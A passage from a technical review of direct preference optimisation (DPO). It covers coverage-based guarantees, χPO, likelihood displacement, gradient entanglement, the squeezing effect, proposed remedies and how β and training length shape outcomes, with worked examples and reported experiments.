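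They assume that the reference model generated both responses in every pair. The coefficient of a policy π (a rule that assigns probabilities to responses) is then the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under the reference model, averaged over π's own responses. It equals 1 for the reference model. A policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient of 2 if the reference model gives that response 50% of the time, and 20 if the reference model gives it 5% of the time.

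Theorists use the coefficient to bound how far a trained policy π̂ falls short of some comparison policy π̄ in average true reward, J. With n preference pairs, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound has the form

$$J(\bar\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

In a single-policy guarantee, C is the coefficient of π̄ alone. Training then does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, regardless of what other policies the model can represent. Since the reference model's own coefficient is 1, the trained model also can't be much worse than the reference model. An all-policy guarantee uses the largest coefficient among all the policies that the model can represent, which is huge for a language model. If the model can learn to always give an answer with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰, C is at least 10³⁰ and the bound is useless.

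According to Huang and colleagues, who draw on earlier theory, DPO has only the all-policy kind of guarantee. They conclude that over-optimisation happens because existing methods use the data badly, not because the data contain too little information, in which case no method could avoid it. A method can instead be pessimistic, judging each policy by the worst reward consistent with the data. A policy that relies on unseen responses then scores poorly, because the data can't rule out that those responses are bad. Collecting labels on the model's own new responses would also supply the missing information, but at extra cost.

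Poor coverage affects RLHF too, because its reward model learns from the same pairs. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods for rewards that are linear in a set of features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear up to normalisation. The statistical error shrinks like √(d_R/n) for RLHF and like d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy parameters and n is the number of comparisons. Halving β doubles this part of DPO's error but also reduces the bias towards the reference model. Both error bounds get worse if the compared responses hardly differ in some feature, because the comparisons then carry little information about that feature's weight. Nika and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty does not solve the coverage problem for either method.

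### A bad answer that never appears in the data

Huang and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand, with one prompt and four possible responses. The reference probabilities depend on the number of preference pairs, n. When n = 10, they are 50% for y₀, 5% each for y₁ and y₂, and 40% for y₃.

The learner has to choose between two reward functions. Both give y₀ a reward of 0.5 and y₃ a reward of 0. The true one gives y₁ a reward of 1 and y₂ a reward of 0, and the false one swaps these two values. Ten pairs contain 20 sampled responses, so the chance that neither y₁ nor y₂ appears among them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In that case both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the false one.

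DPO then multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At β = 0.1, the weight of y₂ before rescaling is 0.05 × e¹⁰, or about 1,101. The weight of y₀ is 0.5 × e⁵, or about 74, and the other two weights add up to less than 1. The bad response y₂ therefore gets about 94% of the probability.

| | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference model | DPO, β = 0.2 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
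|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 5% | 53% | 94% |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 40% | 3% | under 1% |
| Average estimated reward | | | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

As β falls, the estimated reward rises and the true reward drops, which is over-optimisation. Yet all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no margin can exceed 1. The recorded pairs contain only y₀ and y₃, and the margin of 0.5 between them predicts that people choose y₀ 62% of the time, which is exactly the true rate. Over-optimisation therefore occurs here without an unlimited margin or any error on the recorded comparisons.

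With the false reward function, raising β improves DPO's average true reward only until around β = 0.55, where it peaks at about 0.34. Always answering y₀ would earn 0.50. The data cover y₀ well, with a coefficient of 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should approach 0.50 as n grows.

The preferred response y₀ also loses probability in the example, even though it beats y₃ by the correct margin. Huang and colleagues connect this to reports that DPO lowers the probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses in language models. They attribute it to the restricted set of reward functions. Each candidate function rates one rare response above y₀, so the learner has to choose between y₁ and y₂ without having seen either. If the reward for each response could be set independently, these data would give no reason to rate y₂ highly. The example shows that bad extrapolation can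 make DPO fail when the margins are small, but it doesn't show how often language models extrapolate this badly.

### A penalty that grows with the probability ratio

Huang and colleagues trace the failure to the KL penalty, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio z = π/π_ref. When a response becomes 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model, log z is only 6.9. The possible error in its estimated reward grows much faster. Let e(y) be that error and ε its root mean square over the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over the trained policy's responses satisfies

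$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[z\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[z^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\;\varepsilon$$

The coverage coefficient C therefore limits how much the reward estimate can mislead, and penalising C makes the method pessimistic. Up to an additive constant and a factor of 2, C is the χ²-divergence, which is the average of ½(z − 1)² over the reference model's responses.

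Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), adds this divergence to the KL penalty. The combined penalty is β times the reference model's average of

$$f(z) = z\log z + \tfrac12 (z-1)^2$$

The derivation then follows DPO's. At the optimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability equals a constant for the prompt, λ(x), which keeps the total at one. This gives

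$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(z) + \lambda(x) = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \lambda(x)$$

In the Bradley–Terry model λ(x) cancels, as β log Z(x) did for DPO, and the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\phi(z_w) - \phi(z_l)]\big), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The change from DPO is a single line of code. The logarithm has to stay because a pure χ² penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, where the formula for the reward no longer holds. The logarithm's weight can be arbitrarily small without affecting the guarantee.

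The new term changes how far a response's probability can rise. Suppose the rewards span a range of R. The average of z over the reference model's responses is 1, so at least one response has z ≤ 1, and for that response φ(z) ≤ 1. Any other response has a reward at most R higher, so its φ(z) is at most 1 + R/β. If its own z is above 1, log z is positive and z is smaller than φ(z). Hence

$$z \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta} \quad\text{for χPO}, \qquad z \le \exp\!\Big(\frac{R}{\beta}\Big) \quad\text{for DPO}$$

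The second limit comes from the same steps with log z in place of φ(z). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, χPO can make a response at most 11 times as likely as under the reference model, and DPO can make it at most about 22,000 times as likely. The limit also applies to the combined probability of a group of responses. If the reference model gives all the unseen answers to a prompt a combined probability of 0.1%, χPO can raise that total to at most 1.1%.

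In the four-response example, with the same false reward function, χPO's optimum gives y₂ a probability of about 15% at β = 0.2 and 26% at β = 0.1, compared with 53% and 94% under DPO. The probability of y₀ rises to about 70% or slightly more. χPO's average true reward peaks at about 0.37, only a little above DPO's best of 0.34, so the practical difference at n = 10 is that a poor choice of β lowers the true reward less. At β = 0.05, however, χPO still gives y₂ about 45%.

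χPO restrains only increases in probability. When z falls towards zero, log z dominates φ(z) and the method behaves like DPO. A pair with a unanimous label could therefore still increase its margin forever by pushing the dispreferred response towards a probability of zero. χPO as published prevents this by clipping the margin at ±2R, beyond which the pair has no gradient. It thus combines a constraint on unseen responses with an upper limit on the margin, and a good result for the full method, such as the one Huang and colleagues report on summarisation, doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

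Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for χPO. The bound includes a bias of about βC, where C is calculated for the comparison policy alone, and an over-optimisation error proportional to 1/(βn). Raising β increases the bias and reduces the error, and choosing β to balance them gives a shortfall proportional to √(C/n).

The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with true rewards between 0 and R, and that the reference model generated the data. It also assumes that the trained model can represent the optimum under the combined penalty, that the implicit rewards it can express are bounded, and that training fully minimises the loss. The best β depends on C, which is unknown. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose this β from data, though a β set without knowing C still gives a weaker bound, proportional to C/√n. The bound also contains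 a factor of e^(2R), which is about 7 at R = 1 and about 22,000 at R = 5.

The single-policy guarantee depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee if preferences can be arbitrary, including cyclic. They construct two problems in which the data cover an optimal policy well, yet every method falls short by a fixed amount on at least one of them, however many pairs it is trained on.

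### The dispute over adding a supervised loss

A simpler remedy is to add ordinary supervised training to DPO, so that the model keeps giving probability to responses like those in the data. The combined objective, to be maximised, is the DPO log-likelihood plus

$$\alpha\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where α sets the weight of the supervised part. Liu and colleagues argued for this combination in 2024, in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. By Huang and colleagues' account, Cen and colleagues and Fisch and colleagues proposed variants of it in the same year.

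The argument for adding a supervised loss to DPO starts with a pessimistic procedure. It judges each policy by the reward function that makes the policy look worst while still fitting the data, then chooses the policy with the best worst case. Liu and colleagues proved a single-policy guarantee for this procedure, but it is hard to carry out with a language model. They therefore reversed the order, choosing the reward function first and then the best policy for it, which simplifies to DPO plus the supervised loss. The two orders give the same result if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Huang and colleagues object that neural networks don't meet this condition.

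The four-response example shows why the order matters. A pessimist who considers both reward functions prefers y₀, which is worth 0.5 under either, to y₂, which might be worth 1 or 0. If the learner has to settle on one reward function first, the best policy for that function favours y₁ or y₂. The supervised loss can't correct that choice, because the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ the same probability and the two candidate policies therefore have identical supervised losses for every α.

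A convex set would solve the problem because it would include the average of the two reward functions. This average gives y₀, y₁ and y₂ a reward of 0.5 each and fits the recorded pairs equally well. The supervised loss would then favour the corresponding policy. At β = 0.1, that policy gives y₀ a probability of about 83% and y₂ about 8%, and its average true reward is almost 0.50.

Huang and colleagues turn the example into a proof for every β by adding a second prompt on which a large β performs poorly. With a probability of at least 6%, the data contain neither rare response. When β is at most 1/(2 log n), the combined method can then do worse than always answering y₀ by at least 1/16, however large n is. When β is larger, the gap can be at least a constant divided by log n. Increasing the data from 10,000 pairs to a million reduces that lower bound by only a third, but reduces χPO's upper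 bound by a factor of ten.

This counterexample disproves a general guarantee for DPO plus a supervised loss, but it doesn't show that adding the loss is useless in practice. The proof relies on a set of just two reward functions and on ties being broken unfavourably. A large network can represent far more functions, possibly including one close to the average that makes the method work here, but neither the guarantee nor the counterexample establishes whether training would find it.

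## The view that shared parameters move the wrong probabilities

A third explanation is that all responses depend on the same weights, so training can't change the probability of one response alone. An update that widens the margin between the preferred and rejected responses also changes the probabilities of other responses, and it can make the preferred response less likely. This fall in the preferred response's probability while the margin grows is called likelihood displacement. The DPO loss permits it because the loss depends only on the margin. Researchers disagree about what causes it and how often it does harm.

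### Both responses can become less likely

In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter language model, on 100 preference pairs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives mean log-probabilities in nats.

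| Epoch | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The margin between preferred and dispreferred responses grew by 116.9 nats after the first epoch, which is what DPO trains for. But the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61.1 nats on average, equivalent to a factor of more than 10²⁶ in probability. The margin grew only because the log-probability of the dispreferred responses fell almost three times as much. Nobody trains this long on so few pairs in practice, and the run did not measure the quality of the model's answers.

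This could not happen if every response had its own parameter, as in the three-response simulations. Let a response's probability be proportional to e^z, where z is that parameter (its logit). A gradient step on a pair raises z_w by some amount c, lowers z_l by the same amount and changes no other logit. For a small step, the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx c\,(1-\pi_w+\pi_l), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \approx -c\,(1+\pi_w-\pi_l)$$

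The first is always positive and the second always negative. Large steps have the same effect, because no other logit rises as much as z_w. Only a step on a different pair can make the preferred response less likely in such a model, but in a language model a step on the pair itself can also do so, because the two responses share parameters.

### Overlapping gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, blame the overlap between the gradients of the two responses, which they call gradient entanglement. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. After one small DPO step at learning rate η,

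$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \approx C\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

with C = ηβσ(−margin). Subtracting the second change from the first gives C‖g_w − g_l‖², so the gap never shrinks. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever the inner product g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖².

For example, suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and their cosine is 0.6, so their inner product is 1.2. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes by −0.2C and that of the dispreferred response by −2.8C, so both fall and the gap grows by 2.6C. With these lengths, any cosine above 0.5 makes the preferred response less likely. Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred response often has the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that both responses fall than that both rise. Both do sometimes rise, and in safety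 training this would mean that an unsafe answer becomes more likely while the margin improves.

C is a positive factor common to both changes, so at a given point in training, β, the learning rate and the current margin affect how fast the preferred response's probability falls, but not whether it falls. Stopping at a finite margin would limit the fall without turning it into a rise.

The overlap should be large when the two responses share many tokens. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ only in one word in the middle. Training makes the preferred version of that word more likely, but it can make the words after it less likely, even though they are the same in both responses. Suppose the model predicts the next word with 99% confidence after the preferred version and 90% after the other. A logit's gradient is larger when the model is less certain, so training pushes the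 next word's probability down after the dispreferred version more strongly than it pushes it up after the preferred one. If both predictions rely on the same parameters, the net effect is downwards, and a longer shared ending contains more words that can become less likely in this way.

They tested this by training GPT-2 Small to label the sentiment of tweets. In one data set, the responses were "Positive" and "Negative". In others, both responses ended with the same additional words, such as "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement". The probability of the preferred response rose only in the one-word data set, and it fell further with the longer ending than with the shorter one. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

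The pattern fits the theory, but the formula didn't predict it correctly. With both endings, the preferred response's probability fell even though the measured inner product stayed below the threshold at which that fall should start. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation is too loose.

Sasaki and Sato found signs of the same overlap in larger models. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a representative difference g_w − g_l were close to zero, compared with 4–20% for g_w alone. They attribute the gap to shared tokens, whose contributions cancel in the subtraction.

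### Probability that moves to the opposite answer

Shared words can't be the whole explanation, because displacement also occurs when each response is a single token. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave three models a statement and asked whether they agreed with it. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers for one epoch, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

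| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
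| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when probability moves to an equally good response, such as from "Yes" to " yes" with a leading space. They call it catastrophic when probability moves to much worse responses, as when a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" starts answering "Yes". The catastrophic cases arose when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. The results were similar without the initial supervised fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO, so the effect requires neither that phase nor an unlimited margin.

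The explanation lies in how a model computes logits. It represents the text so far as a vector h, the hidden state, and each token v in its vocabulary as another vector, W_v. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. DPO changes h in the direction W_w − W_l, which changes every token's logit by an amount proportional to

$$W_v\cdot(W_w - W_l)$$

Suppose the vectors for "No" and "Never" differ in only one dimension, where "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +2. The update then moves h in the positive direction, and a move of 1 changes the logits by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". If the model starts at 10% for "Never", 85% for "No" and 5% for "Yes", it ends at about 2%, 45% and 53%. The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by one nat, which lowers the DPO loss, but the model now answers "Yes" more than half the time. This happens because subtracting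 two similar vectors removes what they have in common, which here is the meaning "no".

Training also changes the token vectors, and that part of the update raises the probability of "No" much as if its logit were independent. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability always rises if the hidden state is frozen and the model starts out undecided between several tokens. This is consistent with the results of Razin and colleagues, whose explanation relies on changes in the hidden state.

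For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the hidden states, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of each response,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. Researchers tested this by sorting the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and training separately on groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking. The groups ranked the same by score as by displacement. The preferred responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups and much less likely in the highest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict displacement, which is a problem for explanations based on shared words alone. Pairs with a longer dispreferred response also tend to score higher, because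 hidden states from different responses usually have positive inner products.

The most worrying result comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, to refuse more of the unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench test set. Each model generated two answers per request. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. Both models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

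After training, Llama's refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests. Some requests that had initially produced two refusals now got harmful answers. Training had no goal other than refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. Poor coverage of the starting model's behaviour can't explain it either, because each model had written the responses itself.

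Training only on pairs of refusals also lowered the refusal rate. Training only on pairs of harmful answers did too, but that result is weaker evidence for displacement because the preferred response was itself harmful.

Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign when models are trained to follow general instructions, because DPO has improved many models at this. Refusal training is unusual because it often compares two acceptable responses, while the alternative to both is dangerous.

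### Squeezing probability onto likely outputs

Ren and Sutherland, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), propose a mechanism called the squeezing effect, which doesn't require the two responses to be similar. Lowering the probability of a response that is already unlikely raises the probability of whatever output was already most likely and lowers the probability of nearly everything else.

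The effect follows from the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of one token, l, at some point in the dispreferred response. A step of size c lowers that token's logit by c(1 − p_l) and raises every other token's logit by c·p_v, so likely tokens gain the most. Once the probabilities again sum to one, the change for any other token is approximately

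$$\Delta\log p_v \approx c\,\big(p_v + p_l - S\big), \qquad S=\sum_u p_u^2$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and the target's probability is close to zero, S is 0.46, so only the 60% token gains and the other two lose probability along with the target. If the target is instead the 60% token, both of the others gain. Negative updates are therefore most disruptive when the target's probability is already very low.

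At the first token where the responses differ, the p_v terms from raising the preferred token and lowering the rejected one cancel, so the update is the same as with independent logits. After that token, the responses have different contexts and the terms no longer cancel. Shared weights can then spread the squeezing to other contexts, including those in the preferred response.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the effect on Pythia-410M after DPO on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90 nats and that of the dispreferred ones by 26.35. The log-probability of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85 nats, while that of the rest of the distribution fell by 24.76. They reproduced the same pattern in multiclass logistic regression, so it isn't specific to language models.

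### Do the gradients explode?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, combine several of these observations into an account of why DPO training is unstable. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the dispreferred response's probability, a degradation of training into mere suppression of that response, and a dispersion of the lost probability to unseen responses. They base the account on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

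$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\pi_w}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\pi_l}=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})}{\pi_l}$$

As π_l approaches zero, the derivative with respect to π_l goes to infinity for any β below 1, while the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that the gradient for the dispreferred response explodes and that DPO loses control of the preferred response's probability.

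However, training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. It changes weights, which determine logits, and a softmax probability becomes less sensitive to its logit as it approaches zero. For independent logits, ∂π_l/∂z_l = π_l(1 − π_l), and the factor π_l cancels the division by π_l. Including the effect of z_l on π_w as well gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_w}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin}), \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_l}=\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$$

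The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two responses' logits both equal DPO's gradient weight in size, so neither can exceed β. Suppose both responses start at a probability of 10%, with β = 0.1, and the dispreferred response's probability, π_l, falls to one in a million while the preferred one's stays at 10%. The derivative with respect to π_l rises from 0.5 to about 24,000, while the derivative with respect to the dispreferred response's logit falls from 0.05 to 0.024.

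Yan and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in their appendix. They find that the gradients for individual token logits have the same scale in both responses, and accept that DPO may not cause numerical instability at a single token. But they maintain that the effects can still accumulate over a sequence.

A weaker version of the asymmetry still holds. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus the token's probability, so it is 0.1 for a token at 90% and 0.9 for a token at 10%. As the dispreferred response becomes less likely, its gradient can therefore grow relative to that of the preferred response, which fits the observation by Yuan and colleagues that the dispreferred response's gradient is often larger. But this growth is limited, because the gradient with respect to a token's own logit cannot exceed 1.

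Yan and colleagues also argue that reward models avoid the problem because the derivatives of a reward model's loss with respect to the two rewards are equal and opposite. DPO's derivatives with respect to its two implicit rewards are equal and opposite too. DPO only looks worse in their comparison because they differentiate its loss with respect to probabilities instead of rewards. The real difference is that an error in a reward model's scores doesn't immediately change what a language model writes.

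Their experiments don't depend on the explosion claim. In one, a small neural network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts, and eight of the ten appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses became more likely at first, then declined, while the two responses missing from the data gained probability. The decline was mild when preferred and rejected responses both started at a probability of 12%, and the best responses peaked at around 60%.

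Yan and colleagues then trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on maths problems. They expected less damage when the dispreferred responses start out likely, because their probabilities take longer to approach zero. With pairs written by the 33-billion model, the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% for the smaller model and from 44.5% to 47.5% for the larger one. With pairs entirely from outside sources, the share fell to 26.8% for the smaller model but rose to 46.6% for the larger. The account fits the smaller model's fall better than the larger model's rise.

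### When a fall is harmless

A falling probability for the preferred responses isn't in itself a sign of failure. *From r to Q∗* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) connects the fall to the supervised phase that usually precedes DPO. If that phase has trained the reference model on the preferred responses, and its distribution now matches theirs, the average change in their log-probability is

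$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

Any change to the model, even a good one, then lowers the average log-probability. Suppose the reference model gives each of four good answers a probability of 25%, and DPO raises the best to 70% and lowers the others to 10% each. The model's answers have improved, but the average log-probability of the four has fallen by 0.43 nats.

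In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate at first rises during training as the preferred responses become less likely. Stopping as soon as those responses became less likely would therefore give up some of the improvement.

The argument concerns an average, requires the reference model to match the preferred responses closely, and doesn't explain why the loss should reach 61 nats. Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had skipped the supervised phase. Above all, the formula doesn't show where the probability goes. It goes to the best answer in the four-answer example, but it went to harmful answers in the refusal experiment.

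### Remedies and their measured effects

Most of the proposed remedies weight the two responses differently. Let d_w be the weight on raising the preferred response and d_l the weight on lowering the other. DPO sets them equal. In the general form of the analysis by Yuan and colleagues, when the gradients overlap positively, the preferred response rises and the dispreferred one falls if

$$\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2} \;<\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;<\; \frac{\|g_l\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

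In the earlier example, with lengths of 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.2, the ratio must lie between 1.2 and 3.3. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. Above 3.3, the dispreferred response would start to rise as well.

| Method | Ratio d_w / d_l |
|---|---|
| DPO | 1 |
| Likelihood term with weight λ | 1 + λ/(βσ(−margin)) |
| DPO-Positive | 1 + λ/β while the preferred response is below its reference probability, otherwise 1 |
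| Separate coefficients β_w and β_l | β_w/β_l |
| Gating with gate value k | 1/k |

The simplest remedy adds a supervised loss on the preferred response, −λ log π_θ(y_w | x). In experiments, this reliably stops the preferred response's probability from falling. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the Reddit summarisation data with several losses. Under plain DPO, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses tended to fall, but that of the preferred response rose under all four losses that included a term explicitly supporting it.

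The ratio for the likelihood term grows with the margin because DPO's weight shrinks and the added term's weight doesn't. In the example, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the ratio starts at 1.2 and passes 3.3 at a margin of about 3.1. Beyond that point, further training would raise the probabilities of both responses if the gradients kept the same geometry.

In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering the data raised the refusal rate further. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which favoured pairs containing one refusal and one harmful answer. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses also avoided the problem.

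DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), applies its penalty only when needed. It subtracts

$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \log\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)$$

from the margin, so the penalty disappears once the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model. It was one of the four losses under which Yuan and colleagues saw the preferred response rise. The penalty discourages displacement without ruling it out, since a large enough fall in the dispreferred response can still pay for it. In the GPT-2 Medium run, the changes after epoch 1 would have counted as an improvement under DPO-Positive for any λ below about 1.9β. The method also leaves the margin without an upper limit.

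Yan and colleagues instead gave the preferred and dispreferred responses separate coefficients, β_w and β_l, and lowered β_l. This beat DPO, IPO and SLiC on their maths tests. On a poetry task with β_w fixed at 0.1, however, lowering β_l below about 0.08 brought no consistent gain.

Gradient gating reduces the push on a dispreferred response only once that response has become unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi multiply its log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate

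$$k=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05. Training treats k as a constant at each step, so the model can't reduce the loss by manipulating the gate. The gate also keeps the effective margin smaller, so the push to raise the preferred response takes longer to fade.

The comparison used Pythia-410M and 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The table gives changes from the reference model in nats. Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets, and DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the dispreferred response equally on every pair.

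| Method | Log-ratio gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extended supervised training | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The size of the gap doesn't determine the displacement. DPO after extended supervised training reached about the same gap as gated DPO, yet the log-probability of its preferred responses fell by 12 nats, while under gated DPO it rose by one. The two methods with finite targets, IPO and Cal-DPO, also avoided most of the fall. Gating improved on IPO at an identical gap, so its benefit doesn't come only from keeping the gap small.

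Mouiche and Bahi also report that judges consistently favoured the gated models' answers across 32 comparisons covering different models, losses and types of gate. But the gate's threshold has to be chosen carefully. When they combined extended supervised training with a gate centred on 0.03 instead of 0.10, the gate hardly activated on Pythia-410M, and the preferred responses still lost 5.42 nats.

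## The view that training settings decide the outcome

No training run reaches the infinite margin that would minimise the DPO loss. A run ends after a fixed number of steps, and how far the model has moved by then depends on β, the learning rate, the optimiser and the number of epochs. On this view, bad settings cause the damage, and a well-tuned run ends before the lack of a limit on the margin matters. But the settings interact, and it is hard to tell reliably from the loss or the margin when a run has gone too far.

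### How the margin grows over time

Take plain gradient descent on a single pair. Each step widens the log-ratio gap by the learning rate times the gradient weight, βσ(−βΔ), times g², where g is the length of the gap's gradient with respect to the model's weights. The factor g appears twice because a steeper gradient makes the step longer and also makes the gap respond more to it. If g stays constant, one can add up the steps exactly. Kruzhilov derives the result, which in terms of the margin m = βΔ is

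$$m + e^{m} - 1 = \beta^2 g^2 H$$

where H is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. At a constant learning rate, H is proportional to the number of steps. The exponential dominates at large margins, which is why the growth is only logarithmic. The left side is 152 at a margin of 5 and 22,035 at a margin of 10, so if three epochs brought the margin to 5, getting to 10 would take more than 400.

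In practice g changes. Kruzhilov's estimates of it for whole batches rose from about 250 to more than 360 within the first epoch. Since g enters squared, the margin then grows about twice as fast, though still logarithmically.

### Why a smaller β can move the model less

Kruzhilov argues that the usual view, that a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model, can fail when training is finite. His threshold model assumes that training stops making progress on a pair once the pair's gradient weight falls to a small tolerance, ε (this symbol meant the label-error rate in the earlier section). The tolerance represents everything that ends progress in practice, including noise between batches, a decaying learning rate and the end of the run.

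Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to ε gives 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/ε, and therefore

$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big)$$

Lowering β has two opposing effects here. The factor 1/β grows, because a smaller β requires a larger gap to produce the same margin. The logarithm shrinks, because a smaller β weakens the push from the first step, so the pair stops at a smaller margin. If β is 2ε or less, a range Kruzhilov calls the dead zone, the starting weight of β/2 is already within the tolerance and the pair never moves.

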